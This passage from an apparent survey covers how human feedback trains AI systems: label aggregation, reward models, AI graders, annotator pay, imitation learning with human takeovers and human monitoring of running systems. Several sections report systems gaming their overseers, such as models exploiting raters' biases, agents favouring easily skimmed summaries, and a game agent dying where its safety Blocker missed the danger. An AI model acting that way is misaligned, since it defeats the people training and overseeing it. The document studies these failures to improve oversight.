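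*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared majority voting with Dawid and Skene's method, using three, five and seven votes per item. Dawid and Skene's method did better by 6 to 7 percentage points. The gap was 3.0 to 3.5 points without annotators who answered wrongly on purpose, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed more items than they wrongly flagged. A simpler scheme, which weights annotators by how often they agree with the consensus, did no better than majority voting at three votes. One likely reason is that each annotator's own vote makes up a third of the consensus used to score them. However, Dawid and Skene's method needs votes to be independent, which they were by design here but may not be with real annotators.

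Dawid and Skene's method can detect when an annotator consistently confuses one category with another. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted it to an AI program that reads tissue slides and recovered the program's main errors, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without using the correct answers. A related method, GLAD, also accounts for the difficulty of each example, so it doesn't lower an annotator's rating for missing one that nearly everyone gets wrong. But if most annotators make the same mistake, Dawid and Skene's method will usually rate them as accurate and lower the rating of the person who was right. Known answers give some protection against this. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, fixed the labels of a trusted subset in advance and used each annotator's errors on it as the starting estimate of their error rates.

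### Choosing the most useful examples

Labels cost money, so a developer may want to label the examples that will improve the model most. In active learning, a partly trained model helps to choose the next examples for people to label. The most common version is uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples with the least certain predictions. Suppose the model estimates the probability that each of three logs is harmful as 0.98, 0.52 and 0.03. The prediction of 0.52 is the least certain, so the annotator labels that log. The developer then retrains the model with the new label and repeats the process.

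Uncertainty sampling can miss kinds of misbehaviour that are absent from the model's training data. If no training example shows an agent leaking data through a calendar invitation, the model may score such a log 0.03, and the log will never be sent to an annotator. A developer can guard against this by also labelling a random sample, which is needed anyway to estimate how common misbehaviour is. Uncertain examples also tend to be hard to label, so annotators get little rest from difficult cases. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that considers annotators' mood and fatigue when choosing who should label the next example.

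### From ratings to behaviour

Labels suit questions with a short list of possible answers. Nobody can list all the good ways to cross a busy road or explain a contract, but people can often tell a better attempt from a worse one. Raters make these judgements for use in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually makes the rewarded actions more likely.

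The simplest rating is a score. In TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. The program learns to predict these signals and picks the action it predicts will get the most approval. The rater has to respond quickly, because a late signal may be matched to the wrong action. Scores also drift. A rater who gives a clumsy attempt 7 out of 10 in the morning may give a similar one 5 after seeing several good ones.

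Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead. Others had trained programs on preferences before, but in much simpler settings, and the method behind today's language models descends from this paper. A rater watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network called a *reward model* then learned to predict the choices, using a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

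probability that the rater prefers clip A = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Clips with equal rewards have a 50% chance each, a lead of 1 gives the better clip a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training reduces a loss, which for each comparison is:

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice)

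If the model gave clip A a 73% chance of being chosen and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction, raising B's reward and lowering A's. An "equal" verdict counts as half a choice for each clip.

Reinforcement learning then trains the program on the reward model's predictions, so a person does not need to see every attempt. For example, if raters keep preferring recordings in which the delivery robot waits for a gap in the traffic before crossing the busy road, the reward model learns to score waiting highly. Over thousands of simulated crossings, the robot learns to wait, perhaps also at roads that no rater has seen.

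Training programs on human comparisons of their behaviour took little human time. Raters needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average comparison. The simulated robots took 700 comparisons and the Atari video games 5,500, which came to between 30 minutes and 5 hours of work per task. The comparisons covered less than 1% of what the program did. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched programs that had access to the true score, while results on the games were more mixed. A one-legged robot with no hand-written formula for a good backflip learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

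The raters had to keep working as the program's behaviour changed. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the program found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but nobody wanted. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which produced endless rallies. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people were more consistent when giving comparisons. In a test with computer-generated feedback, comparisons also trained the simulated robots much better than scores did, but neither was consistently better on the games.

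In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Forty contractors, chosen by a screening test, wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers to thousands of prompts. In tests, people preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the trained models added invented information about half as often as the original (21% against 41%). Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

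Besides comparisons, developers can train on the corrections people make while a system is running and the approvals users give to software agents.

### Rewarding what looks right

Raters sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of the answers were random. A reward model can tolerate such errors because they largely cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias shared by many raters doesn't. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for programs that learn from preferences, warns that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for systematic bias, so the reward model can learn the bias as if it were part of the task.

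Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a bias in raters' choices. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one 60% of the time. The rewards that best fit those choices put the confident answer ahead by about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A program that simply maximises reward will give the confident answer every time, even though raters preferred the cautious one 40% of the time. Developers often limit how far training may move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove the bias from the ratings.

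*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a paper by OpenAI researchers, explains that training pushes a model to exploit quirks in how people label. The paper calls it "perilous" to test a model with the same raters who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to produce what they prefer. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with their contractors on 38% of judgements about the sentiment of a text and 46% of those about summaries. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

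Careful experts can also fail when the work is hard. In a study by Huang and colleagues, specialists checked claims in fields where they had published research, and judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Four in five of those claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 80%, if any form of rejection counted. The specialists must have accepted many unsupported claims. If a developer trained a research agent on their verdicts, the agent could earn a high reward for claims that are wrong in ways experts miss.

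Mitchell and colleagues expect a similar problem with the users of software agents, who get tired and approve plans they have only skimmed. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely. They describe the rater as the part of the reward process that a system can exploit. Their argument fits what is known about raters, but it is a prediction, and they don't measure this loop in a deployed agent.

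### Seeing the machine's answer first

An AI model can suggest a label for a person to check. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this arrangement with 410 annotators. Most of the work involved marking the themes in 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccination, with five people assigned to each excerpt. Some annotators saw no suggestions, and others saw labels from the language models GPT-4 or Llama.

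Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have proposed. When they saw the suggestions, they chose 81 to 87%. Telling people the suggestions came from an AI system did not prevent this increase. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts when people worked unaided and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels, a difference large enough to change what a health department would conclude about why people got vaccinated.

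The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from having to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People did feel more confident when they had the suggestions.

These labels would also mislead anyone who used them to test the model. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4 with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. Some of the added labels may have been reasonable, since the themes are open to interpretation, but the 0.79 partly measures GPT-4's agreement with its own output.

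Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When specialists audited the verdicts of AI fact-checking agents over four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. It probably matters that the test claims had definite answers and that the agents had to supply evidence a specialist could check, while Schroeder's annotators saw only a list of themes. The agents also improved from round to round, so a specialist who simply accepted a good agent's verdicts would have improved too.

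Showing annotators the AI model's labels only after they have recorded their own keeps most of the benefit of the model's help. *WhoSaidIt* used this order, and the model still caught clues that people had missed, such as the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. This order takes longer, but it leaves the developer with human labels that the model hasn't influenced.

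### AI graders and written criteria

Every human rating costs money, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an economic shift towards reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model grades the outputs. People still write the criteria. For a medical chatbot, a doctor might write that an answer about chest pain must say when to call an ambulance and must not recommend a dose before asking about other medicines. The grading model checks each answer against the list, and the result becomes the reward. The doctor's job is now close to writing a labelling guideline, and anything left off the list affects every answer the model grades.

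The paid work seems to be shifting towards harder tasks too. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes doctors, lawyers and mathematicians who write problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answer. For Mint's *An AI job boom?*, a researcher interviewed ten data workers in China and Australia, who all said they were getting less work as AI improved and that the remaining work was harder and slower. Ten interviews are too few to show how far this change has spread across the industry.

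AI graders don't tire towards the end of a batch, but they can make the same errors. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unaided people (0.47 and 0.44). Both models are old, but the result shows why a second AI grader is a weaker check than it appears. The same caution applies to statistical methods that assume graders' errors are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) made this assumption when it combined two AI classifiers using Dawid and Skene's method, and it relied on 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

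Graders can also be swayed by what they see first, as people can. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) discusses experiments in which language models gave higher or lower estimates depending on a number they had already seen. A grader that can see an earlier score may give a score closer to it.

A developer can test an AI grader much like a human one, using hidden known-answer items and a sample that people label without seeing its scores. Huang and colleagues had an AI agent replace the expert who settles disputes over a claim. The agent handled challenges from both weaker and stronger agents well, and the researchers see this as a possible route to evaluation that improves without people. Even then, someone would occasionally need to test the agents on new known-answer claims to find out whether they had come to agree on something false.

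### Pay and working conditions

Technology companies seldom employ annotators directly. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research organisation SOMO of almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them. Some intermediaries hire employees, while others pay independent contractors by the task.

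Pay varies enormously:

- General annotators in the Mint interviews normally earned 6 Australian dollars a day or less for work such as drawing boxes around objects in images for drones and self-driving cars. People with doctorates in richer countries could earn 400 to 800 an hour, but such tasks were rare.
- In Brazil the average is under 2 US dollars an hour, according to Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*.
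- Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, puts its own average at 111 US dollars an hour and the average for AI trainers in general at 31. Dagens PS took both figures from Mercor, which has an interest in looking generous.
- Pay also differs between platforms for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for jobs open to US residents. These are advertised rates, and they don't count unpaid time.

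Data workers can spend considerable time unpaid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, includes complaints about unpaid training, waiting for work, time pressure and unclear standards of evaluation. Chinese platforms often pay only once a task has passed an assessment, so people may work for hours and receive nothing. The workers Mint describes didn't know whether a person or an AI agent had assessed them, and had little chance to appeal.

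Such conditions give people reasons to do the work badly. A contractor in bianet's *Humans in the machine* graded and corrected a model's outputs for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she could lose her pay for any task that ran over. Huang and colleagues estimate that checking a single claim in a research report can take hours. A rater who could lose her pay after a few minutes has a strong reason to accept plausible claims without checking them.

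Dias found that job listings often identify a project only by a nickname and don't name the client, and that workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. An annotator who doesn't know whether a pedestrian detector is for a car or a drone can't tell the developer which unusual cases the guideline has missed. That annotator would also be hard to blame for what the finished system does.

Labelling work can end suddenly. In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract. One worker told Arends that tracking software had recorded even her bathroom breaks. Workers linked the lost contract to a Swedish newspaper's report on intimate footage captured by Meta's camera glasses. A developer that drops a whole workforce also loses the people who had learned to apply its guidelines to difficult cases, and has to train and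 test their replacements before it can rely on their labels.

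## Learning from corrections and takeovers

Besides rating what a system has already done, people can teach it by doing the task themselves while it records them, or by taking the controls when it goes wrong. The simplest of these methods is *behavioural cloning*, in which a program learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what the person would do in each situation. If the input comes from a camera, each image is a training example and the person's action is its label.

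### Why copied behaviour drifts

Unlike a label given to a photograph, a steering command changes the camera's next image. Suppose a person drives the delivery robot along pavements for 20 hours and always keeps near the middle. If a program that copies this driving steers a little too far left, the robot ends up closer to the kerb than it ever was in the recordings. The program has no suitable example to copy there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the robot further off course. Engineers call this compounding error.

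More demonstrations of good driving don't necessarily improve a program's driving. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained on recorded human driving to steer a kart in a racing game. It kept falling off the track however many laps it was trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. Another program learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often got the character stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the planner had never demonstrated.

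They also state a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work:

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

T is the number of steps in the task. The error rate ε is the share of steps on which the program picks a different action from the teacher, measured in the situations the teacher encounters. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the extra cost is the program's total cost minus the teacher's.

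For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 100² × 0.01 = 100. Each step adds at most 1 to the total, so 100 is also the highest total possible. A program that matches its teacher 99% of the time could therefore still fail at every step, if its one error in a hundred always came at the first step and it never recovered. Ross and colleagues take a milder case from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It trains on correct items but must later rely on its own predictions. With the same 1% error rate, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

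### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the teacher labels the situations that the program itself gets into:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the program learns from the recording.
2. The program performs the task. In early rounds, the teacher may control a random share of the steps, so that a poor program doesn't spend the whole run stuck in one place.
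3. For every situation in the run, the teacher gives the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new version on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keeps the version that does best in tests.

The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. The limit on the extra cost also improves:

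extra cost ≤ u × T × ε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher handles everything afterwards. If u is 1, the first term for the same task is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 100 under plain imitation. If the teacher can repair any mistake at a cost of at most five steps, the term is 5. If nobody can repair a mistake, as when the robot falls into a canal, u can approach 100 and the advantage disappears.

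The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it should, because the two error rates measure different things. Under DAgger, ε is the error of the best available program across all the situations collected in training, including awkward ones that a good driver never meets, and it may well be higher than 1%. The proof also assumes unlimited runs in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly with u × T, and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't generally have. The bound explains why labelling the learner's own mistakes should help, but it can't be used to certify a particular robot.

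### Who decides when the person acts

DAgger is demanding for a human teacher. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, but under DAgger the vehicle may not carry out their steering commands. If control passes back and forth at random, the vehicle seems to lag behind the wheel, and the teacher may start to overcorrect, much as a remote driver might over a delayed network.

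In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version, the program drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then has sole control until they hand it back, and only their actions during the takeover become new labels. The researchers tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. In the real-car test, the parked cars were simulated and a safety driver sat in the car. The person teaching the program had a second steering wheel, and took control by turning it and gave it back by pressing a button.

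In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, with fewer collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the program was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag spoiled the teacher's labels. HG-DAgger requires someone to watch continuously, and they call it unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger.

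Other methods have the robot request help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two triggers, novelty and risk. It measures novelty by training several versions of the program on different samples of the data and comparing the actions they propose. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of completing the task. The risk trigger detects trouble in familiar situations, such as a ring wedged against the peg it should slide over. The supervisor sets a target rate for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the method adjusts its thresholds to match. The conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for requesting help, which prevents rapid switching.

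| Method | Who or what decides when the person acts | What the person does | Demand on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The training procedure | Labels every step, often without control of the robot | Constant during a run, unless the person labels a recording afterwards |
| HG-DAgger | The person | Takes over, recovers and hands back | Constant watching and quick reactions |
| SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger | The robot, when it predicts that the person would act differently | Takes over on request | Interruptions; LazyDAgger makes them fewer and longer |
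| ThriftyDAgger | The robot, when a situation is novel or risky | Takes over on request | Free between requests, but must grasp a new situation each time |

Ten people tried these methods on three simulated robots that had to put rings on pegs. With ThriftyDAgger the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 under both HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger and 3.0 under SafeDAgger. Between requests for help, the participants played a card-matching game and found 33 pairs with ThriftyDAgger, 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger. Under HG-DAgger they had to watch all three robots and couldn't play.

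The saving is less clear with a single robot. After training, ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 57. However, ThriftyDAgger had used 43.6 human actions per successful training run, compared with 20.3. Hoque and colleagues measure a supervisor's burden as:

burden = number of takeovers × (steps lost in switching + human actions per takeover)

ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 takeovers per run and HG-DAgger needed 1.49. On a measure that adds switches of control to steps under operator control, ThriftyDAgger burdened the operator less only if each switch counts as more than about 38 steps. This measure leaves out the time the operator spends watching, which is most of the work under HG-DAgger.

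A robot that requests help must be able to detect when it needs help. If it is confident but wrong, it won't ask, and the supervisor may be busy with another task when the robot fails. Companies that rely on remote assistants for their vehicle fleets face the same problem.

### Blocking dangerous actions

In reinforcement learning, a program usually has to try a bad action to learn that it is bad. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could prevent the worst of these actions. The person watched a program learn a video game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over from the person.

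The researchers chose three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each. In Pong, the program must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours. They set the Blocker to block any doubtful action, accepting false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

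Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and the program still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

The failures in Road Runner came from a loophole in the game. The program could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the second. An early Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait to be killed in the top right corner, where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

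In a comparison version, the program received a large penalty for each catastrophe but nobody blocked it, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once the program avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer saw examples of the penalty, and further training overwrote what it had learned, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as:

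human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). Examples were easy to collect because the program attempted catastrophes often at first. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations. If training had started with such a cautious program, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, the estimate is at least a year.

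These estimates assume 2017 programs that learn from scratch, and a Blocker that needed fewer examples would take less of a person's time. Even so, the safer a system already is, the longer a person must watch to see what the remaining dangers look like. Saunders and colleagues suggest using programs that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the program nears an unfamiliar situation. Their tests were also easy in that the overseer could avert every catastrophe at the last moment, which isn't possible once a lorry has entered a bend too fast.

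### Corrections on real robots

Robots in a laboratory can learn from corrections within hours. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines a person's corrections with reinforcement learning. An operator first spends about five minutes controlling the robot by hand to collect images of success and failure. A program learns to tell these images apart and supplies the reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising while the operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse.

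The system stores demonstrations and the robot's own experience separately, and draws half of every training batch from each store. Corrections go into both stores, so they have more influence than the robot's own attempts.

| Task | Training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a USB cable into a holder | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
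| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HG-DAgger had the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of correction, so the difference comes mainly from how each system used the corrections. HG-DAgger copies them, including their flaws, while HIL-SERL uses them to reach situations worth exploring and then improves on them by trial and error. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for HG-DAgger.

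Live corrections mattered most on the hardest tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, although the robot still succeeded every time at flipping an object in a pan. They used only demonstrations from the start for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, because the motion is too fast to correct.

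The twelve skills in the study took just under 24 hours of training in total. This only roughly indicates how much work the operator did, since the operator stayed on hand while the robot practised but intervened less and less. Even a robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, which would be costly on a production line.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that HIL-SERL's learning method failed when the robot had less practice time. Its own method, which gives a small bonus for following corrections, achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods on three real tasks, including unbuttoning a shirt, with almost 30% less human effort. The method also improved a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Using two arms, the robot put a bottle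 in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30%.

*BEE* (2026) reports 91.2% average success across three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods given the same amount of practice. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of five real tasks, some involving soft objects, with 20 demonstrations before moving to live correction. Each team chose its own tasks and ran the competing methods itself, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems. Success fell from 100% on a memory card task to 50% on a backpack pocket task, which suggests that hard tasks are still far from solved.

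Some developers also want to relieve the operator of watching the robot. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning program decides when to interrupt the robot, what correction to make and when to return control. The operator remains as a safety backstop.

### Blame for the moments before a takeover

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a takeover provides two kinds of evidence. The person's actions show a way out of the trouble, and their stepping in suggests that the robot was already doing something wrong. HG-DAgger trains the robot only on the person's actions, so it teaches the robot how to get away from a kerb, for example, but not directly which earlier movement took it there.

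That movement is hard to identify because people react late. A method called RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward and uses reinforcement learning to assign part of the penalty to earlier actions. Suppose the penalty is 1, the robot acts ten times a second, and the learning rule reduces the penalty by 5% for each step back. An action one second before the takeover receives a penalty of about 0.6, and an action five seconds before receives about 0.08, if both reliably lead to a takeover. RLIF doesn't need the person's corrections to be good, only their decision to step in. However, if the real mistake came five seconds before the takeover, the harmless actions after it are penalized more than the mistake.

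Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this is a real risk. They recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks, and scored every action with a separately trained program. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times, but the robot had stopped making progress. People seem to tolerate single mistakes and step in when the robot has made no progress for a while, so the last action before a takeover is unlikely to be what prompted it.

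The corrections were imperfect too. They scored lower than planned demonstrations by similar people, and they sometimes reflected a different but equally good strategy, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. *ROVE* (2026) warns that humanoid robots, which are hard to control by hand, can pick up hesitant or mistaken movements if they just copy a person's interventions. *BEE* deals with this by predicting how consistently people would correct each part of a movement. If everyone lowers a plug at the same angle but from different sides, the robot must stay close to that angle but can choose its own approach.

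Rewarding a robot when a person corrects it may teach it to get into trouble. If each correction earns a bonus of 0.1, ordinary reinforcement learning passes most of that bonus back to the mistake that prompted the correction. With a 5% reduction per step, the mistake immediately before the correction gains 0.095. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two separate estimates of how good each action is. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other counts only success at the task, and the system uses only this estimate to pass value back to earlier steps, so the mistake gains nothing from the bonus. When they removed this separation, larger bonuses made performance worse.

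Luo and colleagues advise operators to make short, specific corrections, because long takeovers early in training that end in success make the system overestimate how well the robot itself was doing.

### When nobody steps in

For most of a training run the operator doesn't intervene, and developers would like to learn from that time too. Expert Intervention Learning does so by assuming that the robot was doing well enough whenever the person left it alone. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), such methods work well only if an expert intervenes consistently, which is a lot to expect of ordinary drivers.

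How much silence proves depends on how closely the person was watching. Suppose 10% of a robot's movements are wrong, and its supervisor never interrupts a correct one:

| Supervisor | Share of wrong movements stopped | Chance that an uninterrupted movement was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watching closely | 80% | 2.2% |
| Watching half the time | 40% | 6.3% |
| Not watching | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, silence carries no information, but a system that treats it as approval would learn from every wrong movement as if it were right. Supervisors' attention also fades over a long watch, so silence late in a shift deserves less weight than silence at the start.

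Saunders and colleagues trained their Blocker this way, treating every action the overseer let pass as a "safe" example. Some of the labels they had to correct in Road Runner may have come from dangerous moves the overseer missed, but they don't say which kind of mistake was most common.

*MILE* (2025) notes that earlier methods either require the robot to value the actions that people left alone or give those actions a fixed weight in training, without modelling why the person held back. Its own method learns a model of how interventions happen along with the task. This is a better basis for interpreting a lack of intervention, because a person may hold back when the robot makes a small mistake that isn't worth the effort of taking over. However, the record looks the same whether the supervisor was satisfied or had looked away, so the developer also has to log whether anyone was watching.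 If the robot requests help, the person may see only the moments it selects, and the lack of intervention at other times should not count as evidence.

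## Watching a running system and stepping in

Someone who supervises delivery robots may watch for hours before one does anything dangerous. Psychologists study this kind of work as the detection of rare signals, and many use signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets put forward in 1954. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell a fault from normal behaviour and how willing they are to act on a suspicion.

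### Rare faults and false alarms

Stopping a faulty movement is a *hit*, and letting one pass is a *miss*. Stopping an acceptable movement is a *false alarm*. Suppose one robot movement in 1,000 is faulty, and the supervisor has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 100,000 movements, the results would be:

| | Supervisor steps in | Supervisor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty movements | 90 hits | 10 misses |
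| 99,900 acceptable movements | 4,995 false alarms | 94,905 correct passes |

The supervisor steps in 5,085 times, and only 90 of those interventions (1.8%) stop a real fault. The supervisor judges about 95% of all movements correctly, but acceptable movements outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces far more needless interventions than useful ones. If the developer improves the robot until only one movement in 10,000 is faulty, the share of interventions that stop a real fault falls to 0.2%.

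Faulty and acceptable movements can look alike. A robot close to the kerb may be about to roll into the road, or it may be going round a puddle. *Sensitivity*, or d′, measures how far apart the two kinds of movement appear to the supervisor on average, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For this supervisor, z(0.90) is about 1.3 and z(0.05) is about −1.6, so d′ is about 2.9. The *response threshold* is the strength of evidence at which the supervisor acts. A supervisor who raises it will cause fewer false alarms but also catch fewer faults, even though sensitivity stays the same:

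| Response threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Interventions per 100,000 movements | Share that stop a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% |
| Medium | 73% | 1% | 1,072 | 6.8% |
| High | 43% | 0.1% | 143 | 30% |

With the high threshold, the supervisor rarely interrupts a robot without cause but misses more than half of the faults. Reducing both kinds of error requires higher sensitivity, which might come from a better camera angle or more time to look.

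People become less willing to respond when signals are rare. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes an experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row with a slightly larger disc. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were more common, people caught a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and argued that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then cut back until they respond about as often as signals occur. This adjustment is reasonable, but a supervisor who sees one real fault a month may end up hardly responding at all.

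Expectations can also help the supervisor. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews, reports that people who first practise with frequent signals later detect more of them, even after the signals become rare. This supports training supervisors on many simulated faults before they start work.

More noticeable alarms can raise sensitivity. The chapter reports that people detect more signals when the signals stand out more strongly from the background, last longer (up to about four seconds), or can be both seen and heard. These experiments used simple lights and tones. Making an alarm more noticeable also doesn't reduce false alarms, and a louder siren would make them more annoying. A monitoring program with the 90% and 5% rates above would still give the supervisor about 55 false alarms for every real one.

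An alarm that people trust completely is also dangerous. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe the crash of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 at Detroit in 1987. The crew relied on a system to warn them if the wing flaps were set wrongly for take-off. They had not checked the flaps themselves, the system failed, and only one person on board survived.

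### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, trained British radar observers on patrol aircraft missed more and more signs of German submarines as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments, the whole decline took place within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it in the first 15. Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

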